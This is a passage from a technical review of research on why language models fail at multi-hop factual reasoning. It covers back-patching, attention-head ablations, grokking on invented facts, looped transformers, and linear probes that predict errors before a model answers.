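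A model is more likely to be right by luck when it chooses among four options than when it must produce a name, so these numbers can't be used to correct the two-hop results. They do give some support to the idea behind back-patching, because none of the surviving repairs consisted only of skipped layers. Most of the skipping repairs that Li, Li and Zhou found may therefore have been lucky, while an extra pass through some layers may actually help. But Štefánik and colleagues found that whether an extra pass helps depends on the problem, and a rule for recognizing the helpful passes on one problem did not work on others. An extra pass can apparently help with many kinds of error, so its success is weak evidence that any particular kind occurred.

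The two-hop corrections are unlikely to be pure luck either. In LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching at the last token worked best when the state was moved from an upper layer to a low one, as the hypothesis implies. *Auto-Patching* (2025), a later experiment on two-hop questions, kept the source and target five layers apart and got the highest accuracy with sources around layers 10 to 12. Random successes should be spread more evenly across layers, although some pairs of layers may disturb the network more than others.

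A fairer test would choose the pair of layers on one set of questions and try it on another. Štefánik and colleagues did this with their puzzles. They used training puzzles to choose which layers to repeat, and repeating layers 15 to 18 raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on new puzzles from 27.1 to 44.6 percent. In Qwen3-8B, fitting the layer order to each puzzle's own examples lowered accuracy from 73.3 to 69.9 percent. Biran and colleagues left the choice of layers to future work and said that back-patching was not yet a practical way to answer questions.

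Even a back-patching rate well above chance could have more than one explanation. Liu and colleagues argue that the inserted state restores early information about the later hops, which the model then uses to select its answer. If so, the model need not work through the hops in order, and the bridge entity need not have appeared late.

### When the bridge entity becomes the answer

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, proposed that the bridge entity can cause the error by being too prominent. They compared how LLaMA 2 7B ranked three candidate answers to each of 568 questions about people, such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". The right answer, here Leopold, came first in 52.3 percent of cases. The bridge entity, Mozart's mother Maria, came first in 42.4 percent, and the person reached by leaving out the first relation, his wife Constanze, in 5.3 percent.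 The comparison leaves out every other name the model might have given.

The word order may explain why the bridge entity does so well. The hidden states at "mother" don't depend on the later word "spouse", so they are the same as in the prompt "Mozart's mother is", where the next word should be "Maria". The upper layers therefore prepare "Maria" as an answer. If the last token reads from those layers, it receives the name in a form ready for output.

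To trace this, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou measured how much each small component v of a layer raises the log-probability of the model's prediction s when it is added to the incoming hidden state h:

importance(v) = log P(s | h + v) − log P(s | h)

The upper layers at "mother" mattered much more in the errors than in the correct answers. Activation patching gave the same pattern in three models. This position's share of the total effect rose from 1.7 percent in correct answers to 5.4 percent in errors in LLaMA 2 7B, from 5.0 to 18.0 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 11.2 to 21.5 percent in Llama 3.2 3B.

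They partly agree with Biran and colleagues. In LLaMA 2 7B, the last token takes up the information from "mother" at about layer 28, which leaves only the top few layers to get from Maria to her husband, Leopold. Those layers do make Leopold more likely, but the same information makes Maria, the result of the first hop, even more likely. On this account, the lateness matters because the remaining layers don't raise Leopold's probability enough to overtake Maria's.

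The comparison is partly circular, though. The importance score is for whichever answer the model predicted, which is Leopold in the correct cases and Maria in the errors, so the place where the network computes Maria naturally matters more when the output is Maria. A more direct test would be to block attention from the last token to "mother" in only the top layers. If the account is right, the model should then answer Leopold more often.

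Their repair adds a component to the model, which they call back attention. After a normal run, it lets a low layer read from the higher layers at every position, and then the network runs again with the result added. They attached it at layer 6 and trained only this component. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5 to 47.8 percent in Llama 3 8B and by 30 to 34 points in three other models. Unlike the search for a pair of layers, back attention can be used without knowing the right answer. In the Mozart example, the trained component carried states from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" to layer 6 at the last token, as the account requires.

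But training can improve a model for many reasons, and the researchers compared the four models only before and after training, without a control that received the same training but no backward connection. Accuracy also rose on tests without any bridge entity, such as single-digit arithmetic, where Llama 3 8B went from 72.7 to 97.0 percent. Like repeated layers, back attention seems to help with errors that have quite different causes.

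Both accounts of two-hop errors may be right for their own prompts. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", both relations come before "Imagine", so the network should be less likely to prepare "John Lennon" as the next word at that point. According to Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, models are less accurate with the possessive wording. If so, the wording alone determines which internal process is likely to fail, and someone who studied only one wording would wrongly explain errors on the other.

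### Attention heads that favour the wrong token

Competition between candidates can also cause errors in a written chain of thought. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four open models seven tasks in which the number of steps can grow while the method stays the same. In one task, a coin starts heads up, as many as 50 people in turn either flip it or leave it, and the model has to say which side is up at the end. The models wrote out every step.

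Most of the errors were of a few kinds. On the coin task with 50 people, 78.6 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's errors occurred when it wrote the wrong person's name at the start of a step. The experimenters could therefore focus on a single token and use methods designed for short answers on a text of several hundred tokens.

At that token, both names were present. For two of the upper-layer heads that contribute most directly to the output, the wrong name had an average rank of 2.5 among all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the right name had an average rank of 4.3. The team then ablated each of the model's 784 heads in turn. Some were necessary for both right and wrong predictions. The others that mattered fell into two almost separate groups, one supporting right predictions and the other supporting wrong ones. Removing a single head from the second group could raise the average probability of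 the right name by about 60 percentage points.

They located these heads using only ten correct and ten incorrect predictions, and the largest of 784 effects measured in such a small sample will tend to be exaggerated. But they then ablated selected heads on 100 new errors and 300 new correct predictions in each of two tasks. The ablations repaired many of the errors and generally left the correct predictions intact. Because they had chosen the intervention before seeing these cases, this is much better evidence than a success found by searching until something works.

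The next step was to correct errors while the model was still writing. For Qwen2.5-7B, they drew up a list of eight heads that were involved in several kinds of error. A small separate model read the text so far and chose which heads to switch off. It acted only when the main model was unsure of its next token, which they measured by entropy:

H = −(sum over all tokens t of p(t) log p(t))

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The entropy threshold was 0.3. In another version, an oracle (a detector that already knows where the errors are) replaced the threshold.

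| Model | Original accuracy | Heads off when unsure | Heads off at known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

Averaged over the seven tasks, the automatic version gained 6.8 points in Qwen2.5-7B and the oracle version gained 19.6. Both versions use the same heads and the same model to select them, so the difference of almost 13 points must come from knowing when to intervene. About two thirds of the possible gain depends on information the system doesn't have when it runs by itself.

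Low entropy on the errors explains much of the difference between the automatic and oracle versions. On a sample of 100 errors in the coin task, Qwen2.5-7B had an average entropy of 0.097. Entropy can't be negative, so at most 32 percent of those errors (0.097/0.3) can have reached the threshold of 0.3. The model gave most of its wrong names a probability close to 1. On this task the automatic version gained 12.1 points, 37 percent of the oracle version's 32.9, which is about what one would expect if the detector missed most of the errors.

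The oracle also makes the repair look more powerful than it is. It identifies when the token the model is about to write is wrong, which would help even without knowing which head to remove, because the right token is often among the next candidates. Li, Li and colleagues tried forbidding the model's first choice and drawing another token, which helped slightly on the coin task and did considerable harm on two others. They probably used the entropy threshold to decide when to do this, since replacing only tokens known to be wrong could hardly reduce accuracy. If so, the oracle version still lacks its most important control. In a more reassuring control on three tasks, removing a random head worked less well than removing the one chosen by the trained selector, with or without the oracle, so the choice of head matters.

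The function of these heads is less clear. All eight heads on the list for Qwen2.5-7B are in the first four of its 28 layers, and five are in the first layer, where a head can only combine information about the words themselves. They are therefore unlikely to contain a wrong line of reasoning, but they may affect which earlier words the later layers can find. Two of the eight are also needed for the coin task, so a head that promotes errors in one task can be essential in another. The team's name for them, "erroneous processing heads", describes the effect of removing them on particular predictions, not a fixed function.

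The method also raised the average from 60.1 to 64.5 percent in a 14-billion-parameter model, and from 43.6 to 47.6 percent on three tasks in a small reasoning model. On a set of longer school math word problems, the gain was less than two points in both models tested.

### Repair and cause

Suppose that at the last token of the Imagine prompt, "Yoko Ono" has a score of 5 and another name has a score of 6. An intervention that adds 2 to Ono's score will correct the error whichever of three causes produced it. The representation of Lennon may have formed too late, leaving Ono's score too low. Or it may have formed in time, but a shortcut raised the other name's score or an attention head lowered Ono's. The correction shows that the gap was small enough to close, but not which of these caused it. Repairs with CREME have the same limitation.

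Removing part of the network is in one respect more informative than back-patching. Back-patching adds a computation that never happens in an ordinary run, so a fault in that computation can't have caused the error. An ablated head, however, was active when the model made the error, and if the error disappears without the head, then the error depended on it. But errors also depend on heads that the model needs to produce any sensible answer, right or wrong, so dependence alone doesn't explain why the model failed on this question and succeeded on a similar one. Setting a head's output to zero may also put the network in a state that never occurs naturally, which is a known source of misleading results.

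To show that a part of the model caused the error, an experimenter would have to find how that part differs between failures and successes, and then show that giving a failed run the normal value repairs it and giving a successful run the abnormal value produces the same kind of error. To test the delay hypothesis, one could take a prompt that LLaMA 3 8B completes correctly and keep information about Lennon out of the hidden states above "Imagine" until layer 12, which is about where it first becomes readable in the failures. If the model then makes the errors that it makes on other questions, the delay is enough to cause them. If it still answers "Yoko Ono", a delay of that length can't be what went wrong.

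None of the three studies did this in full. Biran and colleagues found a difference in timing in some models but tested only the repair. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou found that the bridge entity's position had more influence in the errors, but they didn't increase that influence in a correct run to see whether the model would then answer with the bridge entity. Li, Li and colleagues came closest by showing that wrong predictions depend on certain heads and that removing those heads often brings back the right token. They could complete the test by copying such a head's output from a failed run into a successful one and checking whether the model then writes the wrong name.

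## Models trained on facts the experimenters chose

Outside researchers rarely know what a finished model was trained on, so they can't easily tell whether a right answer was memorized, or whether a wrong one arose because the model can recall a fact only in certain phrasings. Training a model on invented facts removes both uncertainties, because the experimenters choose every fact and combination of facts in the training data.

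They can also rule out wording as a cause of errors. In most of these experiments, each entity and each relation is a single made-up token. A fact is three tokens (an entity, a relation and a second entity), and a two-hop question is an entity followed by two relations, so there is only one way to ask each question.

### How a model learns to chain facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) began this line of work with *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They gave each of 2,000 entities 20 random facts and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts and a large sample of two-hop questions. A random 5 percent of the facts, called isolated facts below, never appeared in any two-hop question. The other 95 percent are called practised facts.

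The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, mostly by memorizing answers. Until then, it never got more than 9.2 percent of new questions about practised facts right. With about 50 times as much training, its accuracy on these questions approached 100 percent. This delayed generalization is known as grokking. On questions about isolated facts, its accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

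Using the logit lens and a form of activation patching, Wang and colleagues found that the lower five layers retrieve the bridge entity and the upper layers retrieve the second fact. They explain the slow change by counting what the network has to store. If N is the number of practised facts and φ is the number of two-hop training questions per practised fact, then

memorizing every answer takes N + φN stored items

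chaining takes at most 2N

Chaining can require storing a fact twice, once in the lower layers for the first hop and once in the upper layers for the second. With φ = 7.2, memorizing requires storing 8.2N items and chaining at most 2N. Training penalizes large weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores fewer items, and the change to chaining came sooner when the penalty was stronger.

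The model fails with isolated facts for the same reason. Training does not reward storing a second copy of them, so the upper layers never acquire one. A comparison task supports this explanation. To determine which of two people is younger, for example, the model could look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers. It needed no second copy, and after long training it succeeded with isolated facts too.

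### Which hop fails

Wang and colleagues tested questions in which both facts were practised or both were isolated. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) added questions that combine one practised fact with one isolated fact, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used these to find which hop fails. The model in the second paper also has eight layers, and it learned from 38,000 practised facts, 2,000 isolated facts and 273,600 two-hop questions. The table shows the accuracy of this model and of a looped version, discussed below, on new questions.

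| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | almost 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0% | 84% |

The ordinary model fails whenever the second fact is isolated. It can recall the isolated facts when asked directly, and all the questions have the same format, so neither missing knowledge nor wording explains the failures. The experimenters chose at random which facts to isolate, so other properties of those facts are unlikely to explain the failures either.

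To learn why an isolated first fact does so little harm, the experimenters examined the hidden state above the first relation at layer 5, where the bridge entity is clearly readable. They took a two-hop question from the training data and replaced this state with one from a different fact that leads to the same entity. In the running example, this would mean replacing the state after "the performer of Imagine" with the state after "the husband of Yoko Ono". If the network represents John Lennon the same way in both contexts, it should still give the right answer.

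Early in training, the swap usually made the model fail. Swaps from practised facts began to work at about the time the model began to answer new questions about practised facts. Swaps from isolated facts began to work later, as the model began to answer questions whose first fact was isolated. Putting random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the answer depended on that state.

The paper concludes that the model generalizes because its representations of an entity in different contexts become similar. The matching timing is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The state above the first relation can't depend on the text that follows it, so swapping in a state from an isolated fact is almost the same as asking a two-hop question that begins with that fact. The two accuracies would therefore rise together under nearly any explanation. The swap does show that this one state carries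 what the upper layers need from the first hop.

If the first hop works, the fault must be in the second, which takes place in layers 6 to 8. When the model learns an isolated fact, the lower layers retrieve the answer by layer 5. The upper layers only have to turn that answer into an output, so they never learn to look up the fact. In a two-hop question, they receive the bridge entity and the second relation and must look up the fact themselves.

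Two measurements support this account. In the first, multiplying the layer-5 state by one fixed matrix predicted the final hidden state almost perfectly for single facts, so the upper layers were doing something very simple. The same method was clearly less accurate for two-hop questions. In the second, the experimenters blocked attention in layers 6 to 8. Accuracy on single facts hardly fell when the relation could no longer attend to the entity in those layers, but accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero when the second relation could no longer attend to the position of the bridge entity.

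Anyone with access to the training data could predict these errors by checking whether the second fact was practised, without examining the model's hidden states. The internal account adds an explanation of why practice matters and a prediction of what should repair the errors.

### Two remedies that test the diagnosis

If the upper layers fail only because they never learned to look up isolated facts, training them to do so should fix the failure. The experimenters saved the layer-5 states of entities and relations from two-hop training questions, paired them to match the isolated facts, and fed the pairs into layer 6. They then trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the right answers, alternating this with ordinary training. After 7,750 steps, compared with 3.5 million in the original training, the model did much better on questions with an isolated second fact, although it had never been trained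 on a two-hop question containing an isolated fact.

This training gives the upper layers almost exactly the input they would receive in such a question, so it comes close to teaching the second hop itself. Its success is little evidence of whether the model can reason more generally. It is good evidence for the diagnosis, though, because supplying only the supposedly missing part repaired many of the errors.

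The other remedy changes the network. A looped transformer passes the text through the same layers more than once, so a fact that it has learned for the first pass is also available in the second. The looped version in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses one set of weights for the bottom four layers and the top four, and it answered most questions with isolated second facts correctly. (An appendix gives lower figures for this kind of model, about 80 percent when only the first fact is isolated and 60 percent when both are, so the exact results depend on the set-up.)

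Looping also changed how the network represents the bridge entity. The experimenters measured the cosine similarity between the entity's state at layer 5 during a two-hop question and its state at layer 1 when the prompt names it. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.00 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one.

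Sharing weights does several things at once, so the experimenters tried to imitate its effects in networks with separate weights. In one version, they gave the upper four layers extra training on all the facts, presented as the bottom layer normally receives them. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent when only the second fact was isolated, as the diagnosis predicts. But it reached only about 4 percent when both facts were isolated, and it fell from over 80 to about 6 percent when only the first was isolated. Training the two halves separately raised accuracy to 15 percent with both facts isolated and 25 percent with only the first isolated. Access to the facts therefore explains part of the loop's success, and the rest seems to depend on the two halves using compatible representations.

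*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) ruled out the possibility that a looped model succeeds just because it does more computation, by comparing two passes through four layers with one pass through eight. Only the looped model learned to combine isolated facts, even though the logit lens found the right bridge entity in the ordinary model's hidden states. With four passes instead of two, the looped model learned the skill in about 2,000 rounds of training instead of 7,000. On longer chains, however, too many passes made the predictions worse, a problem the paper calls overthinking.

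### When the bridge entity is readable but unusable

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave looped models a harder test in *DiscoLoop*. They created two separate sets of 500 entities and used only one set in two-hop training questions. The looped model correctly answered 71.1 percent of new questions about that set, but only 8.3 percent of those about the other set. The facts were available to the second pass, because it uses the same layers as the first and a single pass was enough to recall every fact.

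After the first pass, the logit lens gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost exactly 1 in both sets. Researchers often treat such a reading as evidence that the first hop has worked. It had worked here, but the model still got more than 90% of the questions about the isolated set wrong. The state that the logit lens read was quite different from the entity's embedding, the list of numbers that enters the bottom layer when the prompt names the entity. Their cosine similarity was 0.33 for the practised set and 0.27 for the isolated set.

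Fu and colleagues then changed the state between the two passes, without any retraining:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × embedding

The method uses the embedding of the entity the model ranks highest, so it doesn't require the correct answer as input. With α = 0.1, accuracy on the isolated set rose from 8.3 to 25.9 percent, and with α around 0.5, accuracy was close to 100 percent on both sets.

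This is much better evidence about a cause than the back-patching results for pretrained models, where an error counted as corrected if any of hundreds of pairs of layers worked. Here one setting worked for almost every question, and a model can't reach nearly 100 percent accuracy by luck when there are hundreds of possible answers. The repair also resembles a chain of thought, because when a model writes down the bridge entity, its next pass starts from the entity's embedding rather than a state the network produced on the way to an answer.

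The similarity scores don't explain why the practised set did so much better, since 0.33 and 0.27 hardly differ. A likely reason is that the second pass learned from the training questions to use the imperfect states of practised entities, but not those of the others.

Fu and colleagues built the correction into a new architecture and also tested it on invented facts in English. An ordinary transformer got about 40 percent of new questions about the practised set right when it trained on the form "Finley's teacher's wife is", but only about 20 percent with "Who is the wife of the teacher of Finley?" Their architecture got nearly 100 percent with both, so the effect of wording depended on how the network passes on its intermediate answers. The effect can be reversed in pretrained models, which Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou found less accurate with the possessive form.

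Changing the training data can also remove the mismatch between an entity as an answer and an entity as an input. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) added examples in which the model has to repeat an entity it reads. Several kinds of transformer could then combine facts that they had never seen in combination. Without these examples, the hidden state that a first fact produced couldn't replace the entity's name in a second fact. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves for a simplified model that such examples are necessary, because otherwise the representations of the first entity and the bridge entity stay almost unrelated and the model can't transfer what it has learned about one to the other.

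But answering new combinations correctly doesn't prove that a model takes two steps. Lin and colleagues showed that a one-layer model can solve the simplest version of their task by adding up scores:

score of an answer = sum of the scores that each token in the question gives it

The first entity's token gives a high score directly to the final answer, which is a shortcut. When the number of first-hop relations grew from one to nine, this model and a standard GPT-2 got worse together, which suggests that GPT-2 was using a similar shortcut. Larger tasks therefore provide better evidence of real chaining than small ones.

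### Invented facts in pretrained models

All the models so far started with no knowledge. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* added invented facts to models that had already learned from ordinary text. The experimenters made up 693 pairs of facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts, with 30 phrasings of each question. For 450 pairs, the training also included the two-hop question, which requires both facts (in which city was Russ's spouse born?), answered with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, the training included only the separate facts.

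On those 243 pairs, all four models did well when they wrote out their reasoning and no better than chance when they had to answer directly. When answering directly, the two open models gave the right answer about the same probability as a random answer from the test.

The models may have failed because they stored the second fact in layers below the first. But if facts end up in random layers, about half the pairs should be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should be around 50 percent. The experimenters also forced the order in Llama by training the first facts into roughly the first 12 of its 32 layers and the second facts into the next 12, but direct answers remained close to chance. This training also damaged the model's recall of single facts and its written reasoning, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it suggests that storing the second fact in higher layers is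 not enough for the model to answer directly.

In another attempt, the experimenters rewarded Llama during training for representing the bridge entity in its tenth layer. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for the new questions in the test, so the attempt doesn't show whether a well-formed representation would have helped.

Llama did answer some two-hop questions directly when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. It also answered some when the first fact was invented but the second was real. For instance, after learning that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that language without writing "Scala" first. It correctly answered about 65 percent of the questions about the real second facts and about 20 percent of the two-hop questions. If all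 its two-hop successes involved second facts that it could recall, it combined the facts in about 31 percent of the cases where it could recall the second (20/65).

The paper describes this as success when either fact comes from ordinary training, but the experiment tested only real second facts. A real fact about Scala has probably appeared in many contexts and combinations, so it resembles a practised second fact, while the invented fact about Nadia is an isolated first fact. The small models also succeed with this pairing, so the reverse experiment, with a real first fact and an invented second one, would be more informative. If the explanation from the small models carries over, the model should fail.

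*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* offers a hypothesis about the failures it reports that is close to what Fu and colleagues later found. In training, Hay is the output of one fact and the input of another. In a two-hop question without written reasoning, the same hidden state has to serve as both, and a state that is good for producing the word "Hay" may be bad for looking up where Hay was born. Writing the name out avoids the problem. The paper doesn't test this hypothesis or explain why one real fact makes such a difference, but Lin and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Ordinary text teaches models to copy and restate names, which may make the two roles of a familiar name like Scala more compatible than those of Hay.

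### Two hops with every fact in the prompt

*Physics of Language Models* instead uses models trained on ordinary web text and puts all the invented facts in the prompt. The prompt gives three people's birth years and pairs each person with a new person born in the same year. The model has to complete a sentence with the birth year of one of the new people. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3 percent of the time, so the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached roughly 50 percent after a trillion tokens of training, did only a little better than guessing.

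A missing second copy can't explain these errors, because the network doesn't need to have stored any of the facts. The order of the layers is also an unlikely explanation. The sentence "Ann was born in 1987" comes before "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", so the network could already retrieve Ann's year while processing the sentence about Bob, leaving only one retrieval for the end. An unfamiliar format is probably not the cause either, since other kinds of facts and other wordings gave much the same results, and three worked examples in the prompt made no noticeable difference.

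The paper's explanation is that ordinary text teaches this skill very slowly, and it recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in training. It doesn't test that recommendation on these models or look for the failed step in their hidden states. Longer training alone may be enough to teach the skill. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Llama 3 8B, which is the same size but had much more training, could combine some facts in a prompt that also contained ten unrelated pairs.

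### What carries over to ordinary models

The most complete causal account of a reasoning error so far comes from small models. The experimenters can produce the error by leaving a fact out of the two-hop questions, trace it to particular layers, and repair it by changing what they identified as the cause. No study has done all three in a large pretrained model.

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 answered many of the two-hop questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* without writing any steps, so the total failure on isolated facts does not simply carry over to these models. Their training data may have included many of the facts in other combinations, or the models may have learned a more general method. Nobody outside the companies can check which, because the training data are not public.

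A model may also gain less from chaining facts when it trains on ordinary text than when it trains on the artificial data. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, delayed generalization needs more than about 5.4 two-hop training questions per fact, while a standard collection of questions based on Wikipedia has about 0.5. At that ratio, by Wang and colleagues' count, memorizing the answers would take 1.5N items, and chaining could take just as many. To test real facts, the experimenters had to select an unusually dense part of the database Wikidata, built around 100 well-connected people. Looped models trained from scratch on those facts answered 74 to 79 percent of questions correctly when only the second fact was isolated, and 62 to 66 percent when both were.

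Some findings from pretrained models fit the account. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues found much stronger evidence for the first hop than for the complete route in LLaMA 2, as expected if these models fail at the second hop. Back-patching is similar to adding a loop for one token, but its success supports the account only weakly, because repeating layers also helps with problems that have no bridge entity.

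How computation is divided between lower and upper layers is less certain. In the small models, one layer separates the two hops. In Llama 3 8B, the order in which entities become readable varies from question to question, and none of the studies above shows that its upper layers merely output answers that lower layers have found. Looping seems to have some value outside artificial tasks. Fu and colleagues trained models with 440 million parameters on ordinary text, and adding their correction to a looped model raised its average score on seven general tests from 49.3 to 50.5. None of those tests isolates two-hop questions, so the gain doesn't show that the same mismatch causes errors in models trained on ordinary text.

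## Predicting errors before the model answers

Researchers without access to a model's training data can still try to predict its errors from the text of a question or from the hidden states the model computes while processing it. They can apply both methods to the same questions, which allows the most direct comparison between surface features and internal states.

Hidden states may hold the prompt's information in a more usable form, though they contain none that the prompt lacks. For example, the way a particular model represents the words "the performer of Imagine" might reveal whether it has learned much about the song, which the words alone don't.

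### Training and scoring a linear probe

A linear probe bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. To train one, researchers give a model hundreds or thousands of questions and save the hidden state at the end of each prompt, before the model writes anything. They then let the model answer, grade the answers, and search for the weights that best separate right from wrong. The usual method is logistic regression:

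P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list with one weight for each number in h, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a probe can fit a few hundred questions perfectly by chance. Researchers therefore penalize large weights and test the probe on questions it wasn't trained on.

The usual measure is again the AUROC, the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the probe scores the right one higher. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three questions the model answers correctly, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two it answers wrongly. The right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

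The AUROC doesn't need a cut-off between "will succeed" and "will fail", and always predicting success scores 0.5 however accurate the model is. But the AUROC depends heavily on the mix of questions. If half of them are single-digit sums and half are olympiad problems, almost any measure of difficulty will score close to 1. An AUROC of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a question-only baseline on the same questions.

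### Probes against words and length

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared linear probes with two such baselines on mathematics and programming problems. One baseline used only the number of words in the question, and the other used TF-IDF, a standard statistic that gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a question and the fewer other questions contain it. The table shows some of the AUROCs. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort.

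| Model and task | Problems solved | Probe | Word statistics | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 80.9% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort, mathematics | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort, mathematics | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
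| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort, mathematics | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The probes predicted errors best in most settings, often by a clear margin. The exceptions are Qwen2.5-1.5B, where question length predicted errors better than the linear probe did, and the DeepSeek model, where word statistics did slightly better.

The probe's score for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as the model reasoned for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues think long reasoning makes the internal signal harder to read. But the score for predictions from word statistics also fell, from 0.68 to 0.58, so most of the decline isn't specific to hidden states. The mathematics scores are averages over three tests, one of which has only 30 problems. At high effort GPT-OSS-20B solved 28 of them, so the probe's score on that test depends on where the probe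 ranked the two failures.

Their results on about 3,000 competition problems are more reliable. The probe predicted how often the model would solve each problem, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual success fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. The correlation for word statistics fell from 0.42 to 0.25, so the probe's lead stayed about the same. Both probably fell because the outcome of a long attempt depends more on what happens after the prompt, which is not available to any predictor at this stage.

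These competition problems also have difficulty ratings based on students' exam results. Probes predicted these ratings much better (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than they predicted the model's own success rate. But difficulty for students differs from difficulty for the model, and at every effort level, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own successes predicted its failures better than the students' ratings did. This matters because the ratings are a far stronger question-only baseline than a word count.

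Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tried to subtract a surface feature from the hidden states themselves. He gave Qwen3-4B 444 programming tasks, of which it solved 178 at the first attempt. For each of the 2,560 numbers in a hidden state, he estimated how it changes with the length of the prompt and removed that part:

new value = old value − (a + b × number of tokens in the prompt)

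where a and b are fitted separately for each number on the training tasks. The AUROC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842, compared with 0.657 for a predictor that used length alone. More flexible length-based predictors did no better than 0.657.

This rules out prompt length as the main explanation, but difficulty and vocabulary are more plausible ones. The tasks range from easy to hard, and Di Cicco didn't include a baseline for either factor. On the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues got 0.83 to 0.86 from word statistics alone for three other small models. Those models had five attempts at each task, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that vocabulary might account for much of the 0.842. Di Cicco also limited each program to 1,024 tokens, so the probe may have partly predicted which tasks need long programs.

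Reading the model's state before it answers at least keeps the answer out of the comparison. The probes in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), by contrast, read the model's state as it judges a finished program, so they can also pick up flaws in the code.

### When the kind of question changes

A predictor may score well because it has learned which topics in a particular test are hard. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, checked for this by training on one set of questions and testing on others. They used a very simple probe. If μ₁ is the average hidden state for questions that the model answers correctly and μ₀ the average for the rest, the probe's direction is

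w = μ₁ − μ₀

and a question's score is how far its hidden state lies along w. They calculated w from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main baseline was a classifier that received an embedding of the question, a list of numbers representing its meaning, from a separate OpenAI model. They trained it on the same questions and the same record of right and wrong answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models, with a linear classifier as the baseline.

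| Test questions | Hidden-state direction | Question embedding |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (held-out questions) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K school mathematics | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the question's text predicted errors better than the hidden states did. The linear text classifier beat the hidden-state probe in five of the six models. XGBoost, a more flexible classifier that combines many small decision trees, beat it in all six, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.90. The comparison favored the text, because the hidden-state probe used a single direction between two averages, which is about the weakest probe possible. Still, the hidden states gave no advantage here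 for predicting errors on familiar kinds of trivia.

The result reversed on questions about cities and birth years. There the hidden-state direction outperformed the text classifiers in every model, and the flexible text classifier mostly did worse than the linear one. The text classifiers had apparently learned from the embedding which trivia topics each model is bad at, which was of little use for questions about cities, whereas the hidden states contained more general information.

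That something may be familiarity with the subject. When a model answered "I don't know", its hidden state usually lay at the far negative end of the direction, beyond the states for ordinary wrong answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction also measures confidence.

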